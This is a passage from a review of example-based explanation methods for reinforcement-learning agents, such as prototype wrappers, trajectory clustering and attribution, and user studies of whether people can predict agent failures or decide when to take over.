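| PW-Net | 218.57 | 220.72 | 10.72 | 10.72 |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | – | 13.03 | – |
| Principal Prototype Analysis | – | 220.91 | – | 14.96 |
| PW-Net\* | 112.05 | −10.23 | 8.85 | 8.64 |
| PW-Net\*\* | 111.97 | – | 9.97 | – |
| Fixed cluster centres (k-means) | – | −1.56 | – | −19.47 |

Comparisons are safest within a column. The guide to the original racing agent, Ecosyste.ms' *Self-Driving Racecar with Proximal Policy Optimization*, reports a different average score, about 909, presumably because its creator ran or scored the game differently. Even within a column, conditions were not always equal. Vamshi and Yang state that all methods ran under identical settings, but they took the PW-Net results for Car Racing and Pong from the earlier publication because they could not reproduce its hand-picked prototypes.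 Borzillo and colleagues' 13.03 in Pong is the best of eight set-ups, the lowest of which scored 11.84.

With these reservations, PW-Net and both automatic methods match the original agent in Car Racing, and the automatic methods also match it in Pong. Vamshi and Yang found the same in four more tasks: a lunar lander, a swinging two-part pendulum, a simulated body that has to stand up, and BipedalWalker.

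For those four tasks, Vamshi and Yang gave PW-Net stand-ins instead of hand-picked prototypes. They describe these in one place as class averages and in another as the recorded states closest to a pure action, such as full force on one joint and none on the others. PW-Net still earned about as much reward as the original agent, for example 74,980 compared with 74,931 in the standing-up task. Crude prototypes were thus good enough for a high reward, as the steering example would suggest.

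The poor results for k-means seem to contradict this, since cluster centres are no cruder than class averages. But the k-means baseline may differ from PW-Net in more than its prototypes. It did less badly in the energy-storage version, where it also learns its final weights. It got 14.72 compared with the original agent's 24.44 in one version of the task, and 13.94 compared with 14.70 in another.

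### Why PW-Net\* has two such different scores

PW-Net\* scored 112.05 in one Car Racing experiment and −10.23 in the other, although its two Pong scores were nearly equal. The Car Racing difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the reported spread was only 0.30 in the first experiment and 2.20 in the second.

The two groups use the label for somewhat different methods. Borzillo and colleagues learn the prototypes and the final weights, and use a single transformation network throughout. Vamshi and Yang's version adds the clustering and separation terms. Training length may also differ, since Vamshi and Yang train their wrappers for 10 passes through the data, while the temperature schedule alone takes 30 passes in Borzillo and colleagues' Shared-PW-Net.

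Borzillo and colleagues' action errors suggest one way the method can fail. They measured the average squared difference between the wrapper's actions and the original agent's, which was 343.80 for PW-Net\* and 2.88 for PW-Net\*\*. The two versions differ only in when they apply prototype projection. When projection happens once at the end, it replaces the vectors that the final weights had adapted to, and no further training corrects the mismatch.

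A squared error of 343.80 corresponds to a typical error of about 18.5, although steering only ranges from −1 to 1. If the game limits every command to the permitted range, an output of 20 has the same effect as an output of 1. Neither paper tests this, but it could explain why the two variants earned the same reward despite such different errors. It could also explain the gap between the papers, because with the controls stuck at their limits, a small difference in training might determine whether the car constantly accelerates or constantly brakes. In Pong, the wrapper takes the action with the highest score, so wrongly scaled outputs matter less.

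Shared-PW-Net learns prototypes and actions together and still matches the original agent, which is a counterexample to Vamshi and Yang's case against doing so. Their comparison did not include it. Borzillo and colleagues credit its success to the slots and the cluster initialization, but it still scored between 211 and 219 in Car Racing with random initialization, so the slots are the more likely cause.

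### Equal reward and equal behaviour

A wrapper can choose actions through prototypes and still earn as much reward as the original agent. This is not very surprising, because PW-Net replaces only a linear layer and keeps the encoder, which does most of the processing. But in the energy-storage task with both stores and all operating costs, PW-Net's reward was 7.43, about 40% less than the original agent's 12.42. In three simpler versions of the task, its reward was within 7% of the original's.

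Equal reward does not show that the two agents behave alike. In Pong, Shared-PW-Net picked the original agent's action in 88.08% of states and scored about a point more. PW-Net agreed with the original slightly more often, in 88.93% of states, but scored about a point less. Vamshi and Yang's wrapper beat its original by almost three points, but they do not report how often the two agreed. They suggest that good prototypes help a wrapper generalise better than the agent it copies. If so, the wrapper plays better because it departs from the original, and its prototypes explain its own choices rather than the original's.

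The agreement figures also don't measure how much each disagreement affects play. Pong has six actions, but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still, so some actions must have the same effect. The 12% disagreement may therefore include both choices that make no difference and moves that decide a point. Amitai and Amir's method of letting both agents play on from each disagreement would help separate the two, but it would require running the game many more times.

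In Car Racing, the average squared action error was 0.06 for PW-Net and 0.44 for Shared-PW-Net, while their rewards differed by less than one point. If the errors are averages over the three controls, they correspond to typical differences of about 0.24 and 0.66 per control, and 0.66 is large for a steering command between −1 and 1. Two agents can evidently earn nearly the same reward while driving quite differently.

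In the energy-storage task with only the hydrogen store, the k-means wrapper earned the most, with 9.38 compared with 7.66 for the original agent and 7.48 for PW-Net. However, its squared action error was 8.44, compared with 0.13 for PW-Net. An operator who wants the most profit might choose the k-means wrapper, but PW-Net is better for understanding the original agent because its actions are far closer to that agent's.

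Reward is therefore the appropriate test if the wrapper will replace the original agent, and action agreement is appropriate if the original will stay in use. Neither measures whether the prototypes help people, which is why the evaluation of PW-Net and the work by Vamshi and Yang also included user studies.

### Prototypes from the start of training

ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, learns its prototypes and policy together using a modified version of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own bell-shaped distribution of actions. A prototype can therefore represent pushing a joint gently backwards, for example, without a second prototype for the opposite direction.

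In eight tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module, ProtoSAC earned about as much reward as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. Equal reward is a more suitable test here because ProtoSAC isn't copying an existing agent. But the reward doesn't depend on which states people consider similar.

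## Examples that cover stretches of behaviour

The prototypes in PW-Net are single states, and HIGHLIGHTS scores states individually, though it shows a few steps around each. Other methods use longer units, such as a phase of a game or a whole run. These methods must define when two stretches of behaviour are similar, which is harder than comparing two states because the stretches can differ in length and speed.

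### Dividing a game into phases

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the action values in a video game from its last few frames. They recorded 120,000 game states along with the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and looked for phases of play in these embeddings. The automatic version of their method works as follows:

1. An algorithm called t-SNE places the states on a flat map, so that states with similar embeddings lie close together. The network's estimate of the reward still to come serves as a third coordinate.
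2. A clustering algorithm uses the three coordinates to divide the states into groups.
3. The method counts how often the agent moves from each group to each of the others, and drops transitions with a probability below 0.1.
4. It repeats the clustering with different settings and keeps the map that does best on several criteria, such as how predictable the next group is.

The clustering algorithm is a variant of k-means, which assigns each state to the group with the nearest mean. The variant also takes account of the states just before and after:

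group of x_t = the i that minimises Σ ‖x_u − μᵢ‖², summed over u from t − w to t + w.

Here μᵢ is the mean of group i, and w is the number of steps included on either side. Suppose there is only one coordinate, two groups have means of 0 and 10, and the agent passes through 2, 6 and 1. On its own, the 6 is closer to the second group. With w = 1, the squared distances add up to 41 for the first group and 161 for the second, so the state is assigned to the first group, like its neighbours. This prevents rapid switching between phases, but it can also hide a real event that lasts only one step.

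The viewer sees one picture per group, with arrows between the pictures showing the probability of each transition. Each picture is the average of the group's frames, so it isn't an exemplar. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a hole in the wall would show clearly if it appeared in every frame of the group, but a ball that moved between frames would look faint.

Zahavy and colleagues learned most of what they knew about the phases from a manual version of the method. They coloured the map by features such as the ball's position and clicked on individual states to see the real frames. The Breakout agent first digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall and stays in this phase until the tunnel is finished. It then keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as it can. The Pac-Man agent collects the bonus bricks in a fixed order (bottom left, top right,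 bottom right, top left), which no single state could show. The automatic version found most of the same structure in Breakout.

The clusters depend on which states the coordinates place close together. In a simple maze, an agent had to walk to a ball and back. Clustering by position mixed the outward and return journeys because they used the same corridors, so Zahavy and colleagues had to change the coordinates to separate them. They argue that a deep Q-network learns suitable coordinates by itself, and one Breakout cluster supports this. It contains states in which a bug lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the network assigns them values as high as those of states with a finished tunnel.

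The statistical check is less persuasive. It compared the chosen map with 10,000 maps built from random groups, and none of them scored better. But random groups ignore both the embeddings and the order of events, so almost any sensible clustering should beat them.

### Tracing a decision to training trajectories

A map of phases shows what an agent does but not which experiences led it to act that way. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, address this second question for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. For ordinary models, researchers trace an output to individual data points, but, as *TREX* (2026) notes, an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore trace it to groups of whole trajectories:

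1. A neural network reads each trajectory and produces a vector for every part of it. The average of these vectors represents the trajectory.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories whose vectors lie close together.
3. For each cluster, a new agent trains on all the recordings except those in that cluster.
4. In the state of interest, the method compares each new agent's action with the original agent's. It attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changed the action most.

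If several clusters tie, the method picks the one whose removal least changes the overall encoding of the training data and shows the viewer trajectories from that cluster.

Suppose the racing car learned from 1,000 recorded drives, grouped into ten clusters, and brakes before a hairpin. Ten new agents are each trained without one of the clusters. Nine of them also brake there, but the one trained without the drives that ended in a crash at a hairpin accelerates. The method therefore attributes the braking to those crashes. This is better evidence of a cause than a similar clip would be, because removing the experience changed the behaviour. However, the cause it identifies is in the training data, and it doesn't show whether the car brakes for the curve or for the painted kerb.

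Removing one cluster at a time can miss causes that have a substitute. If two clusters contain hairpin crashes, the car still learns to brake when either one is missing, so the method identifies neither as a cause. Chance can also produce false causes, since two agents trained on the same recordings may act differently in a close decision. Training several agents for each cluster would expose these false causes, but it would take several times as much computation.

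The size of the clusters is another difficulty. The experiments grouped 60 trajectories from a grid world into 10 clusters, 717 from Seaquest into 8, and 1,000 from a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah into 10. The average cluster holds 6 trajectories in the grid world, but about 90 in Seaquest and 100 for the robot. A person who learns that one of these larger clusters influenced a decision still has a lot to watch. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that such clusters can be hard to interpret. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) object that one long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, and they attribute actions to shorter segments instead. For example, if a recorded drive contains a good start and a bad overtaking manoeuvre, only shorter segments can separate the two.

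Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the results. They found partial support for the claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value the agent assigns to its starting state, that the trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern, and that trajectories far from a state can influence the decision there. They could not confirm that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision, although the original study asked only 10 people and theirs only 20. In the original study, which used a simple grid, people were wrong an average of 30% of the time about what had influenced a decision. Deshmukh and colleagues take this as a reason to calculate the influences rather than let people guess them.

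### Landmarks that every successful run passes

In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) study tasks with a fixed starting point, a goal and some element of chance. They summarise a policy by its *landmarks*, which they define as the facts that must hold at some point in every run that reaches the goal under the policy, together with the order in which they must hold. This approach avoids measuring distances between runs.

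For example, a robot has to deliver a parcel to a locked room, and its policy is to fetch the key and then the parcel. Its runs vary because it sometimes drops the key or finds a corridor blocked. But every successful run contains the same four facts in the same order: the robot has the key, it has the parcel, the door is open, and the parcel is in the room. The viewer sees these facts instead of a clip. The order of the first two is informative about this robot, because another policy might fetch the parcel first. The open door is less informative, because the task requires it.

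The rule is so strict that if one run in a million could reach the room through a window, "the door is open" would no longer be a landmark, even though it describes nearly everything the robot does. The summary also leaves out runs that never reach the goal, so it can't show how the robot fails. Because Sreedharan and colleagues calculate landmarks analytically, their method needs a description of the task in terms of facts, which raw video frames don't provide.

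In the user studies, people who summarised a policy tended to choose landmarks as its subgoals. This suggests that landmarks resemble the way people describe a plan, but it doesn't show whether someone who reads the landmarks can predict what the robot will do between them.

### Matching runs of different speeds

Many tasks have no list of facts, so runs have to be compared number by number. If one car takes three steps to slow down and another takes five, comparing their steps by position makes the runs look more different than they are. *Dynamic time warping* deals with this by letting one step in either sequence match several in the other, as long as the matches never go backwards.

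Say that car A's speeds are 9, 5 and 1, and car B's are 9, 8, 5, 2 and 1. The method fills in a table in which each cell holds the lowest total cost of matching the sequences up to that point:

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1).

| | B: 9 | B: 8 | B: 5 | B: 2 | B: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| A: 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
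| A: 1 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, which is 2. The method matches A's 9 with B's 9 and 8, A's 5 with B's 5, and A's 1 with B's 2 and 1. The only unequal pairs are 9 with 8 and 1 with 2, and each adds 1 to the distance.

A third car, C, slows down and then speeds up again, with speeds of 9, 5 and 9. Its distance from A is 8. Comparing only the first three steps in order would put B at a distance of 7 from A and C at 8, so a slower version of A's manoeuvre would be almost as far from A as a different manoeuvre.

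The method achieves this by giving less weight to timing, which is not always desirable. A passenger may care a great deal whether the car brakes gently over five steps or hard over three. When a state has many measurements, their units also matter, because a position in metres can outweigh an angle in radians unless someone rescales them first.

### How many groups there are

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, used dynamic time warping to cluster the weaknesses of trained agents. They recorded an agent's behaviour during safety tests and trained a second agent, the challenger, on the recordings. They then looked for starting positions from which the challenger earned more reward than the original agent. Any difference in reward counted, so the clusters may include cases in which the original agent didn't crash but only walked a little more slowly than the challenger.

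The clustering used by He and colleagues starts with every run in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The number of clusters depends on a chosen cut-off, which they express as a fraction of the largest merge distance. The table gives their averages over five test runs.

| Task | Cases | Clusters at 0.10 | Clusters at 0.20 | Clusters at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
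| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Acrobot (swing up a pendulum) | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

In MountainCar, the number of clusters barely depends on the cut-off, so three or four examples probably cover the main kinds of behaviour. CartPole has either a hundred kinds or four, depending on the cut-off, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. In Walker2D, the strictest cut-off puts nearly every case in its own cluster, and even the loosest leaves 445 clusters, which would take about 74 minutes to watch at one ten-second clip each.

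The effect of the cut-off also depends on the most unusual run. If the largest merge happens at a distance of 100, a cut-off of 0.10 keeps groups separate when they are more than 10 apart. One extremely odd run could raise the largest distance to 300, and the same cut-off would then merge groups up to 30 apart. Groups that were 20 apart would merge, although none of their runs had changed.

He and colleagues report only the number of clusters, without their sizes or a representative run from each. Without the sizes, readers can't tell whether clips from the ten largest clusters would make a useful summary. With 445 clusters and 1,543 cases, those clips could represent as little as 2% of the cases if all clusters were about the same size, or as much as 72% if each of the remaining clusters held a single case.

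Other researchers have set the number for practical reasons. Zahavy and colleagues tried between 15 and 25 groups because they found larger maps too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. The method of Deshmukh and colleagues requires training another agent for every extra cluster. Neither limit shows how many kinds of behaviour the agent has. A better test would be whether an additional example changes what a viewer expects the agent to do, as in the summaries that Lage and colleagues built for particular kinds of viewer. That test requires a model of the viewer or actual viewers.

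### Records of language-model agents

A language-model agent's trajectory consists of the text it writes, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs), and the replies it gets. Two trajectories can record the same behaviour in different words, so researchers convert the steps into labels or embeddings before comparing them.

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a language model to mark passages in an agent's record and label each one with a kind of action. They drew the labels from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers, and sorted them into 10 kinds of action, such as planning and retrieval, with 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. They tried the method on 100 runs from each of three agents. Two of the agents, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, fix software bugs, but executing made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labelled actions and 17.3%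 of HyperAgent's.

To check the scheme, two people independently labelled 20 sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The language model's agreement with one of these people was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. The sample was small, and the sentences came from research papers, which tend to describe behaviour more clearly than an agent's own record does. Gao and colleagues also tested how reliably three models label real records.

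In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) study a much larger set of runs, 64,380 public ones in which agents tried to fix real software bugs. The runs come from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with a framework, the software that supplies its tools and workflow. Ma and colleagues describe each configuration by 16 numbers covering the actions in its runs, their timing, the spread of errors and how productive the runs were. They reduce these numbers to three dimensions and use k-means to group the configurations into five types.

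The clustering sorts 126 configurations rather than the 64,380 individual runs. Each configuration's numbers are medians over hundreds of runs, which are stable but can hide a mixture of behaviours. If half of an agent's runs took 5 turns and half took 45, the median would be 25, though no run took 25 turns. The program that classifies the actions agreed well with people on 500 turns (kappa above 0.85), but that agreement supports the action labels, not the five types.

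Ma and colleagues also found that the same behaviour can mean different things in different agents. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to fix the bug in 47 configurations, but less likely to in 48 others. Someone who learns from one agent's examples that a string of errors suggests a run will fail could therefore misjudge another agent.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) compare runs of the same task. They generated 50 runs per task for each of three language models and converted every action and reply into an embedding. Another network turns each run into a single vector. The average vectors of the successful and failed runs serve as "pass" and "fail" prototypes, and the method predicts the outcome of a new run from its distance to each.

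This grouping can be clearly tested by checking whether the predictions are right. On new customer-service tasks, the method scored between 0.925 and 0.950, depending on the language model. On medical tasks, it scored between 0.777 and 0.865. A score of 0.95 means that, given one successful and one failed run, the method rates the successful one higher 95% of the time.

Gill and colleagues also tested simpler programs that first grouped the steps into clusters. Programs that used only which clusters a run had visited usually predicted the outcome about as well as those that also used the order. With one model on the customer-service tasks, the score was 0.860 without order, 0.868 with pairs of consecutive steps and 0.852 with sequences of up to five. Methods that preserve order, such as dynamic time warping, may therefore add little if the aim is to predict success. However, people still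 need to know the order of the steps to understand how a run went wrong.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) selects examples from clusters, but uses them as input to a language model. For each step in an agent's workflow, the method samples 20 outputs per cluster and asks the model which features distinguish the clusters. A decision tree then tests whether these features predict success. If the tree's macro-F1 score on held-out runs is below 0.6 (1 is perfect), the method leaves that step unchanged. Otherwise it adds corrections, its main output, to the agent's instructions.

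None of the four studies gives people a real run to represent each group. Ma and colleagues provide types and statistics, while Gao and colleagues provide labels, percentages and short summaries, with links to the passages behind them. Gill and colleagues' prototypes are averages that match no actual run, although prototype projection could replace each one with the nearest run with the same outcome.

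Even then, the chosen run might be too long to read. Gill and colleagues put a typical run at 10 to more than 100 turns and at 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the shortest would be about as long as a novel. Gao and colleagues illustrate one way to shorten a run by reducing a bug fix to three turning points: the agent confirms the bug at turn 4, tries a different approach at turn 6 and finds the root cause at turn 9.

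## What people can predict after seeing the examples

Researchers have asked people four kinds of question to find out what they learn from an example, whether it is one frame, a clip or a few turning points from a long run. After showing someone clips of the racing car, they might ask which of two cars drives better, what this car will do at the next bend, whether the viewer would take over the driving there, or how much the viewer liked the clips.

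Someone who answers one of these questions well may still answer another badly. A clip of car B hitting a wall is enough to show that car A is the better driver, but it doesn't show where A brakes. A passenger who correctly expects the car to brake may grab the wheel anyway, because a mistake would be so dangerous. People can also learn more without noticing. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the people taught most effectively did not rate their own understanding any higher.

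### Telling a good agent from a worse one

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by asking people to compare their three Pac-Man agents, which had trained for different lengths of time. People judged the agents' abilities better from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from clips chosen without regard to importance. The task suits the algorithm because a Pac-Man agent's weakness is visible when a ghost is close. Viewers only have to notice which agent escapes, and don't have to work out what either agent does between the clips.

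In Sequeira and Gervasio's study, participants watched clips of agents playing Frogger and judged what each agent was good and bad at. The clips were selected using different interestingness elements, and participants needed to see several kinds to recognise both an agent's strengths and its limitations.

Huber and colleagues tested whether it also helps to add saliency maps to summaries of Pac-Man agents. These maps highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the network. Participants saw either important states or randomly chosen ones, with or without the maps. Those who saw important states understood the agents significantly better. The maps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

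Septon and colleagues had more success with a different addition, reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into the parts of the reward it comes from. For a car on a highway, a chart might show that changing lanes is worth 30 points for speed but only 5 for keeping a safe distance. In two studies, participants had to work out what agents cared about most. The charts were generally more useful than the HIGHLIGHTS clips, though the clips helped further when the agents' priorities differed only slightly. The charts have an advantage because they display the priorities that a viewer of clips has to infer.

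SySLLM, by Admoni and colleagues, replaces the clips with a written summary of the agent's strategy, which a language model produces from a record of the agent's behaviour. Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and identified agents at least as well with them. A sentence such as "the agent collects the key before it goes near the door" gives readers a generalisation that viewers of clips would have to make themselves. But if the language model generalises wrongly, a reader without clips cannot check the sentence against the agent's behaviour.

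### Predicting failure in unfamiliar scenes

People can predict something about an agent from watching it, and an explanation has to improve on that. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* describes an experiment that first measured what people could predict from watching alone. Participants watched a one-minute video of a car driving on a highway until it reached the finish line or crashed. They then completed four prediction tasks and could replay the video as often as they liked.

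According to Vamshi and Yang, a study by Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net's hand-picked prototypes helped people predict both the agent's successes and its failures. To test whether their own automatically chosen prototypes would do the same, Vamshi and Yang recruited two groups of 25 people for a study of the Car Racing agent. One group saw the prototypes, and the other saw only a text saying that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible and that no explanation was available.

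Both groups then looked at the same 20 scenes and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the standard game, and the car drove safely in all of them. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them.

The groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. In the unfamiliar scenes, people who had seen prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the text-only group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. They plot the ratings but report no significance test, so it is unclear how much of the difference could be due to chance.

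The bigger problem is the choice of scenes:

| | Car drives safely | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 10 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar scene | 0 | 10 |

Someone who knows nothing about the agent can get all 20 scenes right with the rule "if it looks odd, it's unsafe". The prototypes could make this rule easier to apply. They show the standard track, so anyone who has them can see that a red obstacle is new. The text-only group could compare each scene only with the ordinary scenes among the 20.

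The ratings of the ordinary scenes didn't drop, which rules out the simpler explanation that the prototypes just made people more pessimistic. But people would produce this same pattern of ratings whether they understood the agent or only noticed which scenes were unfamiliar.

Separating knowledge of the car from the novelty rule requires scenes for the two empty cells. Some would be unfamiliar but safe, such as a new type of road on which the car stays in its lane, or a red obstacle that it steers around. Others would be ordinary but end in failure, such as a standard hairpin where the car arrives too fast and spins. With five scenes in each of the four cells, the novelty rule would be right on only 10 of the 20, no better than chance, so anyone who did reliably better would have to know something about this particular car.

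The most informative scenes would come in pairs that look equally unfamiliar. For example, the same red obstacle could appear on a straight, where the car avoids it, and just after a bend, where the car hits it. Vamshi and Yang would have to record many runs to find such pairs, and they might not find enough. If the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and never on the standard track, a passenger could predict its failures just by noticing that a scene was unfamiliar. That rule would be useful, but a passenger could learn it as well from a photograph of the standard track as from a prototype.

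The control group should therefore see pictures too. These could be random frames from ordinary driving, with no mention of prototypes, or the real prototypes with the action labels shuffled, so that the left turn is captioned "accelerate". If people predicted failures just as well with the wrong captions, they would be using the pictures as a record of what is normal and ignoring the link between state and action that explains the agent. Showing pictures would also remove a difference in tone, since reading about millions of simulations may have reassured the text-only group.

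Even with better scenes, the question would be coarse. A person can predict that the car will crash without knowing whether it will brake too late or steer the wrong way, and an engineer fixing the car needs to know which.

### Knowing when to take over

Huang and colleagues measured the most practical of the four outcomes: whether people would follow the researchers' advice to take over in critical states missing from the robot's set. They first ran a Pong study with 72 participants divided among six conditions.

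Participants first marked which of six game situations they considered critical. They agreed on two, in which the ball had almost reached the paddle. They then saw a set of critical states for a policy and said whether they would take control in each of the six situations. Huang and colleagues made the sets by hand so that each contained at most one kind of error. One set was correct, one showed the paddle making the wrong move, and one left out a critical state. Two others included a state that wasn't really critical, though the error was milder in one of them. In the remaining condition, participants saw no states and only read that the policy won 95% of its games.

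Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took over more often in one of the two critical situations (p = 0.05) and in one weakly critical situation (p < 0.01).

Neither of the other errors, a missing state or a superfluous one, significantly lowered people's opinion of the policy, and the participants who saw such sets took over only slightly more often in the two critical situations (p = 0.11). This weakens the case for the advice, which depends on people noticing when a state is missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt. The groups were also small, with about 12 people each if they were equal in size.

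People were also overcautious. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set still took control in a situation much like one where they had just watched the policy make the right move. They were somewhat less likely to take control than people who knew only the 95% figure.

The main study used two real policies and a driving simulator. One policy trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640, so the two were hard to tell apart by crash rate. But the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the better one could handle.

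Each of the 60 participants learned about both policies from ten critical states per policy, from ten random states, or from a one-minute recording. To choose the critical states, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters and took the most critical state from each. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine scenes, seven of them critical.

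People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups made no such distinction. Those who had watched random states also said they trusted the two policies about equally.

This shows that critical states helped people choose which car to supervise more closely. It is less clear whether they helped people choose the right moments to take over, because the statistical test combined all seven critical scenes. If one viewer raised the weaker car's rating by half a point in every scene, and another raised it by 1.75 points in only the two scenes where that car fails, their averages would be the same, but only the second viewer would know when to take over. To tell them apart, the test would have to compare ratings in the scenes where the weaker car fails with ratings in the scenes that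 both cars handle.

Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take control, whichever policy they were supervising. Huang and colleagues regard this as well-placed trust. Such reluctance is welcome when the policy acts correctly, but the weaker policy failed in some of these scenes, and a supervisor who intervenes less would catch fewer of those failures.

The ten clips could not have supported the advice anyway. The most critical 10% of the recording contained 1,000 states, so a state missing from the clips could easily have been one of the 990 critical states not shown. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a heavy burden on users, who need to know the task and generalise correctly from a few states. They suggest showing more states, critical or not, to correct wrong impressions.

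### What people say they like

In the driving study, the questionnaire was less sensitive than the decisions about taking control. Huang and colleagues found that people who had seen critical states tended to favour the better policy on every question, but the preference was not significant in follow-up tests on the individual questions. Only an item asking whether they agreed with the policy's choice of critical states gave a clear result (p = 0.01). An evaluation that only asked people how much they trusted each car could have missed the benefit.

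Vamshi and Yang also asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how well each prototype represented its action. Automatically chosen and hand-picked prototypes scored about equally for accelerating, but participants slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang call the differences marginal and consider the two methods comparable in practice.

The ratings suggest that people find the hand-picked prototypes slightly more appealing. But a rating shows whether a picture matches a person's idea of the action, and a photograph of a left-hand bend will look like a good example of "steer left" whatever the network does with it. People who choose prototypes by hand are likely to choose such pictures, so it is unsurprising that their choices scored well. People might even learn more from a prototype that looks odd to them, for instance if it revealed that the car brakes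 for shadows. Vamshi and Yang's participants predicted the car's safety only with the automatic prototypes or with none, so the study can't show whether the hand-picked prototypes would have led to better predictions.

### From prototypes to named concepts

Kenny, the lead author on PW-Net, has since worked on explanations that use words instead of example states. Kenny and colleagues' Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) explains a self-driving car's behavior through concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". They tested it in a real car with Motional.

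In the 2024 version of the paper, Kenny and colleagues describe CW-Net as extending PW-Net from specific scenes to general types of scene. They argue that this change makes the method more robust and shows which part of the training data is influencing the car at a given moment. For example, an engineer who sees that the car never recognises cyclists knows to look for a gap in the training data. However, CW-Net can indicate that a scene resembles the "approaching stopped vehicle" scenes but cannot show why. A prototype would at least give the driver a particular past scene to compare with the road ahead.

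The car picks a path as follows:

1. A generator proposes 146 paths that the car could take next.
2. The original planner's encoder turns each path, together with the current scene, into an embedding.
3. A classifier turns each embedding into a probability for each of eight or ten concepts.
4. A final layer scores each path from these probabilities alone, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

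The driver sees the concept probabilities for the chosen path as percentages on a screen. As in PW-Net, the encoder stays frozen. Training adjusts only the classifier and the final layer, so that the concepts match human labels and the chosen path matches the original planner's choice.

In simulation, CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, differing by less than 1% on every measure. However, it often named scenes incorrectly. Averaged over the concepts, it detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct.

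Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept probabilities are the only input to the final layer. This guarantees that the numbers on the screen affect the choice of path, but not that each number represents the concept it is labelled with. The classifier also learns from the original planner's choices, so a value labelled "close to another vehicle" may carry other information that helps match the planner's choice. This could explain how the car drives so well using concepts that it so often gets wrong.

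### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in the car on a private track and recorded what the safety drivers thought before and after considering the explanations. They describe three situations.

In one case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a zone for picking up passengers. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", which means within three metres. The driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and it set off again. This case does not support the claim of causal faithfulness, because the car was running a variant in which the classifier runs alongside the original planner and does not influence the path. Moving the car also changed more than its distance from the parked vehicles.

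In another case, the car kept braking next to a traffic cone, and the driver suspected the cone. Shortly before each stop, the screen showed a peak for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car braked in the same place. Removing the cone was a better test because it changed only the suspected cause and ruled it out. It did not show what the car had mistaken for a vehicle, which a prototype might have helped to identify.

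The last situation involved a cyclist. The probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, even though the car always stopped safely and anyone watching would have concluded that it had detected the cyclist. After noticing this, the driver began turning on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner received no information about cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

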